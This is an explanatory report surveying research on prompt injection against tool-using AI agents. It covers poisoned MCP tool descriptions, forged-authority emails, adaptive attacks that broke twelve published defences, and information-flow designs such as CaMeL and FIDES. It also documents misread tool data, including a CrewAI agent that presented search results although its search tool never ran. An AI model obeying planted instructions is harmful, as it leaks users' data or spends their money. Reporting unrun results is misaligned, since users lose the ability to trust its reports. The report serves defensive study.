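In 1,067 cells of the last group, the agent called a tool on the malicious server itself, which recorded the call and returned a dummy reply. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290, the agent opened the planted file but sent nothing over the network. Therefore, 22.9% is a reasonable measure of how often agents acted on the planted text, and 2.8% is the share of cells in which a secret demonstrably reached the canary.

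The measurements appear stable. A second full run gave an overall rate within 0.1 percentage points of the first, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand. Counting every error as a success would raise the overall rate only to 24.9%, but Claude Fable 5's rate would rise from 0.4% to 13.5%. Most of that model's errors occurred because the provider's content filter, a safeguard outside the model, stopped the exchange before the model produced any output.

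The results may not fully apply elsewhere. The study covers 12 of roughly 50 frameworks that can use MCP. Each test had a single user request, and the researchers measured leaks but not damaged data or interrupted services. All models faced the same scenarios, drawn from published techniques, so some may have resisted because their training included similar examples. An attacker who tailored the text to one model might do better. The researchers also did not test whether each agent could complete its task without a poisoned tool, and an agent that rarely called any tool would have looked resistant.

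### Comparison with MCPTox

An earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), gave higher figures. It used 353 tools from 45 real servers, added a poisoned description to the list that the model read, and recorded which tool the model asked for and with what arguments. Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. The rate was highest against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%.

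MCPTox counted an attack as successful if the model requested a legitimate tool to carry out the planted action. The poisoned tool never ran, and a model that tried to call it counted as having resisted, because the researchers were testing for stealthy attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli used a stricter test, which required the agent to send the call to a tool. Even so, the canary server did not confirm most of their successes either. The two studies used different models and scenarios, so the drop from 36.5% in MCPTox to 22.9% in the stricter test does not show that agents improved, or that a third of intended attacks fail when the tools run.

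The two studies' results differ most for DeepSeek-R1, which complied in 70.9% of the MCPTox tests and 3.6% of the later ones. Differences in the planted text might explain this, or the model may have used tools less often in the later study. Either way, a success rate applies to a model in a particular setup, and deployers should be wary of assuming it holds in a different one.

MCPTox also concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they follow instructions better. Turning on the reasoning mode of one small model, Qwen3-8b, raised its attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 42% of its cells, which suggests that more capable models need not be more vulnerable, at least to attacks that developers already know about.

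### Scanning, comparing and rewriting descriptions

The simplest defence is to scan each description before the model reads it. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for encoded text, unusual length and wording typical of instructions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers. At that rate, it would raise three or four false alarms for an agent with 50 harmless tools. Six of the nine flagged descriptions told the model when to use a related tool, which is useful documentation. The scanner missed the other 25 scenarios because the planted text was somewhere other than the description or didn't match its patterns.

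A scanner of this kind is also likely to miss a description that is false but innocuously worded. Shi and colleagues ran four existing security scanners on 197 real mismatches between description and code, and the best one flagged 50. The developers built these scanners for other purposes, so the result is not a criticism of the products, but deployers who rely on one should know that it can miss such mismatches.

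Another approach is to store a digital fingerprint of each description when the user approves it, then ask for approval again if the fingerprint changes. This would catch altered text with little overhead, since the tested frameworks request the list of tools at most once per session. It would miss text that was malicious from the start, as well as the wallpaper tool if the provider changed the code but not the description. None of the 12 configurations scans descriptions or compares them over time, and vendors rejected all five vulnerability reports that Shaikh and Montaruli filed.

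Ye and colleagues' system, TrustDesc, discards the tool author's description and generates a new one from the code. It first extracts the parts of the program that the tool can reach. It then removes comments and shortens long names, because an attacker could plant text there too. A language model describes the remaining code. Finally, an agent tests the description's claims by running the tool, and TrustDesc removes any that prove false. In one case, the language model had written that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The tool returned an error instead, so TrustDesc corrected the description.

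The researchers tested TrustDesc on 52 tools from 12 servers. Agents completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the ones TrustDesc generated. None of the harmful wording from seven published attacks appeared in the generated descriptions. Seven attacks is a small sample, and the result largely follows from the design, since the agent never sees the original description. In a harder test, another model repeatedly renamed parts of a tool's code to make the tool seem better than an equivalent one. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with 50% expected by chance, and the rate did not rise steadily.

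TrustDesc needs the source code, which deployers usually lack for tools that run on someone else's server. The researchers dropped 8 of the 20 servers in their first sample because those servers were remote or needed a paid account. They also assume that the code is not malicious and leave the detection of malicious code to malware scanners. An accurate description also does not repair a tool. For the trading tool, it would state that orders go through without approval, but someone would still have to add the confirmation step.

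## When a model obeys planted text, is the fault in the model or the interface?

Most of the parts involved in EchoLeak are easy to judge, but the model is harder because its developers had trained it to follow instructions, and it followed one that came from a stranger.

Developers treat this behaviour as a fault. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, includes robustness to prompt injection among its safety tests. Such tests imply that the model should act for its user and ignore instructions from anyone else. By that standard, a model that obeys planted text has failed, so it is wrong to say that every component worked. But the standard assumes that the model can tell whose instruction it is reading. If the interface doesn't provide that information, even a very good model may be unable to comply. The answer matters to deployers because it determines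 whether they need a better model or a different interface design.

### The case against the model

People also receive trusted and untrusted text through the same channel. If a recruiter's assistant found a line in a CV telling them to approve the candidate, they would ignore it because they know what a CV is and who wrote it, even though nothing on the page marks the line as lacking authority. A model usually has the same clues, so if it obeys the line, the fault is arguably in how it interpreted the text rather than in the interface.

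Differences between models support this view. Shaikh and Montaruli gave 18 models the same poisoned tool descriptions, and compliance ranged from 0.4% to 49.7%. Newer models also tend to do better. The table gives results from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, as reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that runs its own injection benchmark. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the planted text to suit the target.

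| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent, safeguards off | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | Rate per attempt |
| Browser agent, safeguards off | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | Rate per attempt |
| Browser agent, safeguards off | Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | Rate per attempt |
| Browser agent, safeguards on | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | Rate per attempt |
| Browser agent | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 129 scenarios |
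| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | After 15 attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | After 15 attempts |
| Coding agent, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | 200 per scenario |
| Coding agent, adaptive attacks | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | 200 per scenario |

Because safeguards were off, the drop from 50.7% to 5.9% presumably comes from the models, and mostly from their training. This is the best evidence that obeying planted text is a defect developers can reduce.

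The safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 60, a larger effect than the roughly ninefold difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it pairs its browser agent with classifiers, separate programs that look for hidden commands in incoming content, and an intervention that steers the model when they find one. A near-perfect score for a finished product therefore partly reflects the software around the model. The 0% for Opus 5 may also reflect such safeguards, since The Decoder describes it as a result in Anthropic's own software.

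OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card covered only known attacks that arrived through connectors, which link the model to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and external content, the route that matters for agents.

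### Small rates over many attempts

An attack with a 0.5% success rate can still succeed if the attacker tries many times. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, that chance is 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000.

The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is a strong one, and it fails in at least one test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for an older model under strong attacks: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some targets evidently keep resisting attacks that work elsewhere, so the formula overstates the risk to them. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, could succeed more often than the formula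 predicts.

Whether attempts succeed independently matters less to an attacker with many targets. If the same text reaches 10,000 agents and works on 0.5% of them on average, the expected number of successes is 50, whether or not the results are correlated.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Even that bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, which is doubtful because attackers do not choose their attacks at random.

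### The case against the interface

The comparison with a human assistant leaves out the physical separation between the two sources. The assistant hears from the recruiter in person or by phone and gets the CV by another route. An agent receives both in one stream of text, where nothing enforces the distinction between the recruiter's instructions and the CV's contents.

The same instruction to delete a particular file can be routine or destructive, depending on who gave it and why, as Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*. An ideal security check would require knowing where each input came from and which input caused the agent's action, but neither fact is explicitly available to the agent. A harness could record where each input came from, because it fetched the text. Finding the cause of an action is harder, because it requires working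 out what happened inside the model.

One proposed remedy is to give the model separate inputs for instructions and data, as Willison had hoped in 2022. *StruQ* (2024) does this and trains a model to ignore instructions in the data input. This improves the interface, but it still relies on the model to ignore those instructions, which training makes more likely but cannot guarantee.

The training can also make a model react to keywords. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that the StruQ model had learned to do this and rejected 70.5% of harmless text. SecAlign, another training method, lowered this to between 24.6% and 36.1%, but the share of attacks it caught fell by 56 percentage points.

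Defences often look stronger in their inventors' tests than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Computer programs, language models and people wrote the attacks, revising them according to how well they worked. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 withstood them.

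Two defences try to make the user's request stand out. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in simulated software. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% against each defence. A contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

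Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. A weak defence may still be useful against casual attackers. Developers have also responded to some of the criticism, since the coding tests in Anthropic's cards use adaptive attacks. The study is strong evidence against trusting a low score from a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't show that every later model is equally easy to beat.

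### Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's impossibility argument

Suppose an agent that handles expenses receives an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if it is not, but the email may read the same either way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* to show that the danger is not always a command hidden in data.

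Their proof takes as given a norm that settles which actions are appropriate. It then has three further premises:

- The agent decides from what it observes, which consists of evidence it has verified and claims it has not.
- There is one situation in which the action is appropriate, and another in which it is inappropriate and which an attacker can bring about by changing only the inputs under the attacker's control.
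- The agent observes exactly the same thing in both situations.

An agent that cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one must act on both with the same probability, p. It therefore obeys the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that acts on only 10% of the attacker's requests will refuse 90% of the honest ones.

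The theorem shows that no policy can avoid both errors in a pair of situations like this. Neither a more capable model nor a human clerk with the same information could do so.

An agent can still be safe under the theorem. If it never pays based on an email, p = 0 and the attacker gets nothing, though honest claimants don't get paid either. The theorem applies only when the two situations look alike to the agent, so it doesn't cover crude injections that differ visibly from honest messages, or agents that can look up the approval in a reliable finance system. It also gives no estimate of how often indistinguishable pairs occur, and a particular deployment may have none.

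Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that their result is conditional. The "always" in their title depends on a further, informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each means of verification covers only some claims. This argument seems plausible for an assistant that handles a general inbox, but it is less convincing for an agent that makes one kind of payment and checks each payment against a register of approvals.

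Their experiments suggest that false claims of authority work on fairly recent models. A user asked an email assistant to do something that did not include sending email. An attacking model, which knew the assistant's standing instructions, wrote emails meant to make it send one anyway. The attacker had three runs at each of 150 scenarios, with up to 15 versions per run. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The assistant's instructions barred it from asking the user before sending, which removed the most obvious check and probably raised these rates.

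This experiment could support either answer. The model read badly, since a careful reader might have noticed that the message supposedly from the user was inside someone else's email. But the harness had fetched that email from outside and could have recorded its origin, and the interface had no way to force the model to respect that record. Filters that read only the email did no better. Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.43 and 0.59 at distinguishing false claims of authority from harmless requests, where 0.5 is chance.

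Some failures involved no attacker. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to email an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 emailed the outsider in 6% of these scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. These failures occurred partly because nobody had told the agent the limits of its authority. When the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate dropped to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models.

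Whether the model is at fault depends on what a good reader in its place could have known. If a model obeys a crude command on a web page, we can reasonably call that a model failure. If it acts on a false approval it could not check, the fault lies with the interface or with the deployer who let the agent act on such claims. Many real attacks probably fall in between, because they contain clues that a reader could miss.

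### How information-flow control works

The software around a model can track whose text the model is reading if the model cannot do so reliably. Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity or trust and blocks flows that break a stated policy. Security researchers developed it for ordinary programs in the 1970s.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how labels combine. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another. Only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both. Trust labels instead include everyone in either group, because if those same groups could have written to the two documents, any of the four people could have influenced the combined text. The label on combined data is therefore at least as strict as the label on each part.

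A deployer can then set two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted data. It may send information only to people who have permission to read it.

Language models mix everything in their context, so the software cannot tell exactly which words shaped an output. The cautious approach is to give the output the combined label of everything the model read. A single untrusted email then makes every later decision untrusted, and the agent can do very little. CaMeL and FIDES both avoid this problem with a design that Willison proposed in 2023. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the design keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

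### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the request, but not the emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, with steps to fetch the emails, summarise them and send the result to the named colleague.
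2. The software runs the program and stores the emails where the planning model cannot see them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary.
4. Before the summary goes out, the software checks where its contents came from and whether the policy allows this call.

A line planted in one of the emails could spoil the summary, but it could not add a step or change the recipient, because the program is already written. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts what a whole program can reach. If the sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can still email out secrets. CaMeL checks each call separately, and a deployer can add it without retraining the model. One weakness is its use of Python, which is so flexible that it is hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove strong guarantees about where data will go.

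The design also limits what the agent can do. A plan written before any model has read the emails suits the request above, but not a request to do whatever the emails ask. Costa and colleagues tested a simpler, stricter design similar to CaMeL on AgentDojo. Their planner hid every tool result and had no second model to read it. No attack succeeded, even without policy checks, but the agent completed only about 46% of its tasks, compared with 84% for an ordinary agent. CaMeL would probably complete more, because its second model lets it handle requests that this planner cannot.

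### FIDES: labels that follow the data

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides a tool result only if showing it would make the planner's context less trusted. It also allows the planner to learn a little about hidden data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar:

1. The planner calls the email tool. The text of the emails carries an "untrusted" label, so FIDES stores it in variables and shows the planner only their names.
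2. The planner asks an isolated model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer. Untrusted text has now influenced it, but only by a single yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, the isolated model copies the date, time and participants into fixed fields, which FIDES stores in another variable.
5. The planner asks to create the event using that variable, and the software checks the labels against the policy before it runs the call.

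An attacker could use a deceptive email to put a false meeting in the calendar, but would have great difficulty using it to make the agent forward the user's mailbox. Strictly speaking, accepting even a yes or no from an untrusted source breaks the rule that only trusted data may influence an action, so the deployer has to relax that rule.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the security test, they paired each task with the attacks available in the same simulated environment. The version they tested did not restrict answers to a fixed form, as in step 2 above. The last column below is a simple average of their results without attacks in the four environments.

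| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 61% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

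FIDES stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell by about 34 percentage points. The paper's headline claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks comes from comparing it with an ordinary agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. Both comparisons are fair, but a deployer who has no such policies today should expect a result closer to the 34-point drop.

Some of the lost tasks are ones that FIDES is supposed to block. Several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what an attacker would want. Other tasks failed because the planner made mistakes, such as confusing variable names. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

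The zero in the security column also depends on choices the researchers made. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them after inspection. The cases they discounted across all the agents included actions that the policies allowed. They also labelled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks target, and a real deployer would not know those fields in advance. But if the labels and policies are right, the protection doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the text, which was not true of any of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

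FIDES might not have stopped the attacks described earlier. It treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, so it does not protect against a poisoned one. By default it also treats replies to the user as harmless, but EchoLeak leaked data through such a reply. The policy engine can check replies too, but the deployer would have to see the need for it.

### Where the two sides agree

Neither side expects a model to resist every attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic, whose results are the best evidence for training as a defense, still calls injection an active area of research and relies on classifiers and human testers as well as the model.

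Critics of the interface still want better models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend training models on pairs of cases that look alike but differ in what the user authorised, and adding a separate layer of software that checks claims against reliable records. The FIDES results show why the two approaches belong together, since a more capable model completes more tasks under strict rules, and the rules limit the damage when the model is fooled.

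Both approaches also need someone to decide what the agent should be allowed to do. The impossibility theorem assumes that decision has already been made, and FIDES can only enforce a policy that a person has written, perhaps by starting from the harms the deployer wants to prevent.

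## How are tool inputs and outputs misread?

An agent can also do harm when two parts of the system interpret the same value differently, even if nobody has planted any text and every policy allows the call. If the value is valid under both interpretations, no check rejects it. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after one program passed another a number without its unit.

### Dates, quantities and money

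A company's financial year often differs from the calendar year. If it runs from April 2022 to March 2023, some people call it fiscal 2022 and others fiscal 2023. Daloopa, which sells financial data, names the year after its start. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026), a study by two Daloopa staff, gave agents access to the company's database through MCP and tested them on 500 questions, each about a single published figure. One question concerned revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023. The agent requested "2023FY", and the database correctly returned revenue for the year it labels that way, which ended in March 2024.

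The best set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 with its reasoning mode on, answered 90.8% of the questions correctly. Confusion about periods accounted for 29 of its 46 errors. Some conventions were harder to guess than the name of a year. For example, Daloopa files a forecast under the period in which the company announced it. One question asked for the low end of a revenue forecast that the software company Domo issued in March 2021, which was therefore filed under fiscal 2020. A common mistake was to look under the quarter that the forecast covered, which gave $60 million, from a later announcement, instead of $56.5 million.

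These conventions also made the agents look worse at questions about non-US companies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93.4% on companies listed in the United States and 87.8% on the rest. The gap disappeared among companies whose financial year ends in December. Accuracy on non-US companies whose year ends in March was 64.7%, although only 17 questions covered them.

Kim and Huang expect that clearer tool documentation could remove nearly two-thirds of the errors, but they did not test this, and a model may fail to apply a convention that it can read. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) includes an example from a public benchmark, where the documentation for one tool said to enter the 1700s as 18. When a user asked about France in the 17th century, the model, Qwen3-4B, sent 16 instead of 17. In another test, a user wanted one five-pound bag of rice, and the same model entered a quantity of five. The benchmark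 checked the written calls without running them. Qwen3-4B is small, and a larger model would probably make fewer such errors.

Agents can make similar mistakes with money. A blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units* (2026), explains that many payment services take amounts in a currency's smallest unit. For US dollars that is the cent, but the yen has no smaller unit in use, so the service expects whole yen. A hypothetical agent that multiplies every price by 100 would charge a customer 500,000 yen for a 5,000-yen order. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) lists errors that models made with financial data, including mixing currencies and combining figures from periods that are not comparable.

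A misread quantity cost one agent most of its money. In February 2026 a stranger asked Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for 4 solana, then worth about $320. The agent decided to send a token named after it instead, and bought roughly $300 worth. According to its developer, pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, it then checked the wallet's balance, found 52 million tokens and sent them all. Almost all of them came from the token's creator, who had given the agent 5% of the total supply days earlier, but a session reset had wiped this from the conversation. The news site SolanaFloor valued the holdings at about $441,000.

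The wallet reported its balance correctly, but the agent mistook that balance for the number of tokens it had bought. A balance doesn't show where tokens came from. The agent could have worked out the size of its purchase by comparing the balances before and after.

### Replies that succeed but leave something out

In a silent failure, an exchange appears to succeed but loses information or meaning, and neither the agent nor the user is notified. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) looks for such failures in ToolUniverse, a collection of wrappers that let agents use scientific databases and software.

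An AI coding agent first compared each resource's website, documentation and wrapper, and listed places where something might go missing. For each suspected flaw, the researchers wrote questions that should expose it without mentioning it. A second agent, running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, answered three to five questions per flaw. The coding agent judged the results, and two researchers then checked 198 cases from 15 resources by hand.

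They confirmed 91 silent failures. They traced 52 to an API, the interface through which other programs use a service, and 25 to a wrapper. They could not place three, which leaves 11 that began in the resource itself or in the agent's reading of a reply. The classification has seven locations:

| Where the failure starts | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The resource | Its own data are ambiguous or incomplete | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified protein under the name of the unmodified one |
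| API, whole function | The website offers something that programs cannot request | KEGG's website can map a user's data onto biological pathways, but its API cannot |
| API, part of a function | The API omits some fields, filters or units | Expression Atlas returns levels of gene activity without naming the unit |
| Wrapper, whole function | The API has a function that no wrapper passes on | AMPSphere's API gives overall statistics, but ToolUniverse has no tool that requests them |
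| Wrapper, part of a function | The wrapper drops fields that the API returned | The BV-BRC wrapper drops measures of a genome's quality |
| Agent's use of the result | The result is complete, but the agent cannot use it, perhaps because it is too long | None confirmed |
| Agent's interpretation | The agent gives a usable result the wrong meaning | The agent read a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 as a raw count |

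In the last example, the agent misread the scale of a score by not applying the formula given in the documentation. ChIP-Atlas collects data on where proteins bind to DNA, and the score measures how strong the evidence for a binding site is. The formula is −10 × log₁₀(q), where q is roughly the share of false findings to expect among results at least that strong. A score of 500 means that q is 10⁻⁵⁰. Every 10 points make q ten times smaller, so a score of 500 does not mean the evidence is twice as strong as at 250.

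Reactome, a database of biological pathways, has two services that use different numbers for the same species. One may use standard taxonomy numbers, such as 9606 for humans, while the other requires Reactome's internal numbers for some operations. An agent that copies a species number exactly from one service to the other can therefore send the wrong value.

### From a capped search to a false claim

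The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB) holds more than 61,000 entries on the structure of biological molecules. Its search returns at most 1,000 rows. Suppose a scientist asks an agent for every entry that matches a broad term, and 10,000 do:

1. The agent sends a well-formed search request.
2. The search succeeds and returns 1,000 rows. Nothing alerts the agent to the other 9,000.
3. The agent lists or counts the rows and describes them as the matching entries.
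4. The scientist, or the next tool in the chain, treats the list as complete.

Such limits are common, and a programmer who knows about one can request the results in batches. The false claim appears in the third step, when "1,000 matching entries" becomes "the matching entries". Singh and colleagues call this silent amplification, because the agent turns a minor limitation into a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Besides undercounting the entries, the agent may calculate wrong averages if the search puts the newest or most relevant entries first, because the 1,000 rows are then not a fair sample of the rest.

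An empty reply can mislead in a similar way. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of medical trials, marks a trial on its website when nobody has posted results. The agent instead received a success message with an empty list of outcomes, which could mean either that the trial had not reported results or that it had found nothing. In the audit, the agent generally told the user about obvious problems, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention possible truncation.

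Of the 198 suspected flaws, each tested with questions written to expose it, 91 (46%) turned out to be real. The share of ordinary scientific questions that run into a silent failure could be far lower. It could also be higher for some tools, since the search for suspected flaws may have missed common ones. Singh and colleagues warn against treating the proportion as representative.

There are other reasons for caution. The paper describes the choice of the 15 resources both as random and as based on documented signs of trouble. One fairly small model answered all the questions. The split between layers is also less firm than it looks from the counts, because the paper attributes the EMDB limit to the API in one place and lists it under the wrapper in another. And some of the 91 look more like missing features than misread replies. For example, an agent that reports that KEGG's API cannot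 map data onto pathways has not failed silently.

The audit shows that these failures occur in tools scientists use, and that many begin before the agent reads anything. A better model could be more careful about calling a list complete, but it could not recover a genome's quality score that the wrapper had dropped unless it had another way to look up the score.

### How models read long results

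Models can struggle to read even a complete reply. Many tools return data as JSON, a text format that nests labelled values inside one another. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real replies from services for tasks such as booking hotels, renting cars and choosing flight seats. The average length of a reply varied by service, from 24,000 to 74,000 characters. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 77%.

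Longer replies made the task harder. As the researchers increased the length from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. The position of the answer mattered as well, and models did better when it came near the end. The researchers then examined 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by hand and found four main kinds of error:

- **Misread structure.** The model found the right field in the wrong record. Asked for the area of one type of hotel room, it gave the area of another.
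- **Ambiguous labels.** A hotel service returned three fields called "name", "room_name" and "name_without_policy", and the model had to guess which one the question meant.
- **Wrong format.** The model found the value but returned it with its label, although the instructions asked for the value alone. The next tool in a chain might reject that.
- **Failed code.** The researchers sometimes had the model write a short program to extract the answer, and the program failed because it assumed the wrong data type or looked in the wrong place.

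Fifty failures from two models are enough to identify these errors but not to estimate how common each one is. The same study found that 13 of the 15 models did better overall when they wrote a program to process the reply than when they read it directly, because programs are good at filtering and adding up records. When the task was to look up one value, 10 of the 15 did better by reading the reply directly. A formal description of the data usually helped, but it could omit the detail that was most important for writing the program. In one service, each price was text beginning with "USD", and only the reply itself showed this.

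Those models are now old, and accuracy has probably improved, though the newer tests measure different things. In Kim and Huang's test a few months later, every set-up with the database tools scored between 80% and 91%. Their tools searched for a series and returned particular figures, while Kate and colleagues gave the models long replies to sift through. In the best set-up, nine of the remaining errors came from choosing a similar but incorrect series, such as gross production instead of net, which resembles the problem of ambiguous labels. Many more came from unstated conventions about dates, which the model could not have discovered by reading more carefully.

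Errors of scale also persist in some newer models. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on the same quantities written in different notations. Mistral Small 4 answered 69.9% of the unit-conversion questions correctly. Its errors showed a pattern of exact powers of ten, which is consistent with giving a number of small units as if it were a number of larger ones. The 69.9% figure averages four types of question with very different results, so it does not describe the model's conversions in general.

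An early misreading does not necessarily ruin the result. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of open-weight models that debated a question over several rounds. Errors in using tools or evidence were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%). Failures to self-correct were much more common in failed debates (94%) than in successful ones (37%). Groups that agreed too early were also 2.8 times as likely as expected to ignore a tool's result afterwards.

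This is encouraging for agents that have a chance to check their work, but less so where the first misreading triggers a payment. It also depends on someone having a reason to doubt the result, and a figure for the wrong year looks as credible as the right one.

### One bad argument, four harnesses

Models also make mistakes in what they send to tools, and the effects depend on the harness. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 32,373 reports from the public issue trackers of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. After filtering, they read 3,037 reports and found 255 bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness reacts in a particular way.

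Of these, 108 were silent errors, 71 were crashes, 34 put an error message where the user expected an answer, 33 were loops of repeated attempts, and 9 left the agent hanging. In one silent error, Codex had edited several files when its harness shortened the context to save space and left out the edits. The agent then drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In another, a CrewAI agent returned what looked like web search results, although its search tool had never run. The user could discover this only by comparing the answer with the log of tool calls.

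The true share of silent errors is probably higher than 108 in 255, because people are less likely to notice a silent error than a crash, and errors nobody notices don't get into an issue tracker.

The clearest evidence that the harness matters comes from 62 bugs that began with an unexpected argument. In these cases, the model called a real tool, but the value it supplied was missing, was of the wrong type or was one that the harness handled badly. The table shows what users saw:

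| Harness | Silent error | Crash | Error in place of output | Repeated attempts | Hang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| LangChain | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| CrewAI | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

LangChain's wrappers often let a tool error stop the run. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can retry, but the model may repeat its mistake. CrewAI often shows the raw error as if it were the tool's output. In one CrewAI case, the model called a tool for questioning another agent but left out that agent's name. The harness filled in an empty value and ran the tool anyway, and the user received a message about a "NoneType" object, which gave little clue to the cause.

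The counts are small, and they do not show that returning errors to the model is a bad design. Nobody files a bug report when the model corrects its call on the second attempt, so the data omit the cases where this design works.

Sometimes the model's argument is a valid string, but the software that receives it follows a different convention. In one Gemini CLI case, the model wrote a description of some code changes and put backticks around the names of functions, as programmers do. The harness passed the description through a command shell, where backticks mean "run this as a command and insert the result", and the shell removed the function names.

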